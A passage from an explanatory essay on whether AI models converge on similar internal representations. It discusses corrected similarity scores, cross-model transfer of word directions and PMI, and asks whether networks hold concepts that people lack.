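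Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of the models had exaggerated this trend. Activations with more numbers can look similar by chance when there are too few examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 20-layer models have 400 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match.

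To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and calculated the same similarity score many times. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data would rarely exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the corrected score is

corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. If shuffled data rarely score above 0.3, for example, an observed score of 0.4 becomes 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

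Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. On a standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They also found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. Unrelated models would share about 10/1,023 of them, or 1 per cent. The models shared more than that, and the correlation between this overlap and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

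Newer work suggests that internal states may also affect outputs in similar ways across models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, applied the Jacobian lens to 45 open models and found that a single rotation, calculated from a set of shared words, could roughly map one model's word directions onto another's, including directions for words outside the set. For example, they took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only model, rotated it into a model that also processes images, and added it to that model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The second model then reported an elephant. Across several models and pairs of objects, this kind of change worked 87 per cent of the time.

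Models that had learned to classify pictures without any text matched language models less well. When Murphy and Brostow transferred directions between the two, the effect was only 20 to 23 per cent as strong as that of the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of this effect also applied to closely related categories, so much of what transferred was fairly general.

The agreement is impressive, but it concerns words and categories that people already have. Murphy and Brostow's main tests used common English words that are single tokens in all the language models, and the picture classifiers had learned categories that people chose. Two models could agree about elephants and dogs while each also had concepts that neither the other nor any person shares.

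They could also share a concept that people lack. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* discusses how Huh's team describe an ideal model of the world. In such a model, the similarity between the representations of two events a and b reflects their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If a occurs 10 per cent of the time, b 20 per cent and both together 6 per cent, they coincide three times as often as they would by chance (0.06/0.02), and the PMI is log 3. The formula doesn't require a or b to have a name. If several data-mining systems all detected the factor behind the falling lifespans, they might represent it in the same way while people still had no word for it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects Huh's proposal for another reason, arguing that the underlying probabilities are not representations, so representations could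 not converge on them.

Landau and Keren deny that similar internal patterns settle what models represent. They also question whether one can assess a state's content without considering what task the system uses it for. If one can't, even identical patterns might have different contents in different systems.

Convergence could still help with the search for alien content. If researchers found a state in one model that they could not describe, they could use familiar words to calculate a rotation from that model's representations to a second model's. They could then apply the rotation to the unfamiliar state and test whether the result has a comparable effect in the second model. If it did, the state would be less likely to be an accident of one model's training or of the method that found it. The researchers would still need to find out whether people could learn the concept that the two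 models shared.

### Whether important alien concepts are rare

If the explanatory optimism that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe is justified, models have few or no important alien concepts. Their account of how networks learn gives this conjecture some support. A network can handle new cases only if it has found regularities in its training data, and those regularities come from the world. Regularities also allow the data to be described more briefly. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. If networks succeed by finding such regularities, they should contain some orderly structure for people to understand.

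But a short description may not be intelligible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that compressing a computer file does not generally make it easier to understand. K in the brewery might be a regular pattern that a network can represent with a few numbers but brewers can describe only with a page of measurements. The argument makes one kind of alien content less likely, namely important network states that are arbitrary. It does not show that the non-arbitrary patterns match human concepts, or that people could learn them all.

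The findings from language models fit the weak version of explanatory optimism, which allows for a few alien concepts, but training on human writing favours familiar ones. AlphaZero is a better place to look for exceptions, starting with the concepts that Schut's team set aside because another network failed to learn them. That failure may only mean that the examples were badly chosen or that the directions did not represent anything. If better examples taught these concepts to other networks but not to grandmasters, that would be the first sign of a difficulty specific to people.
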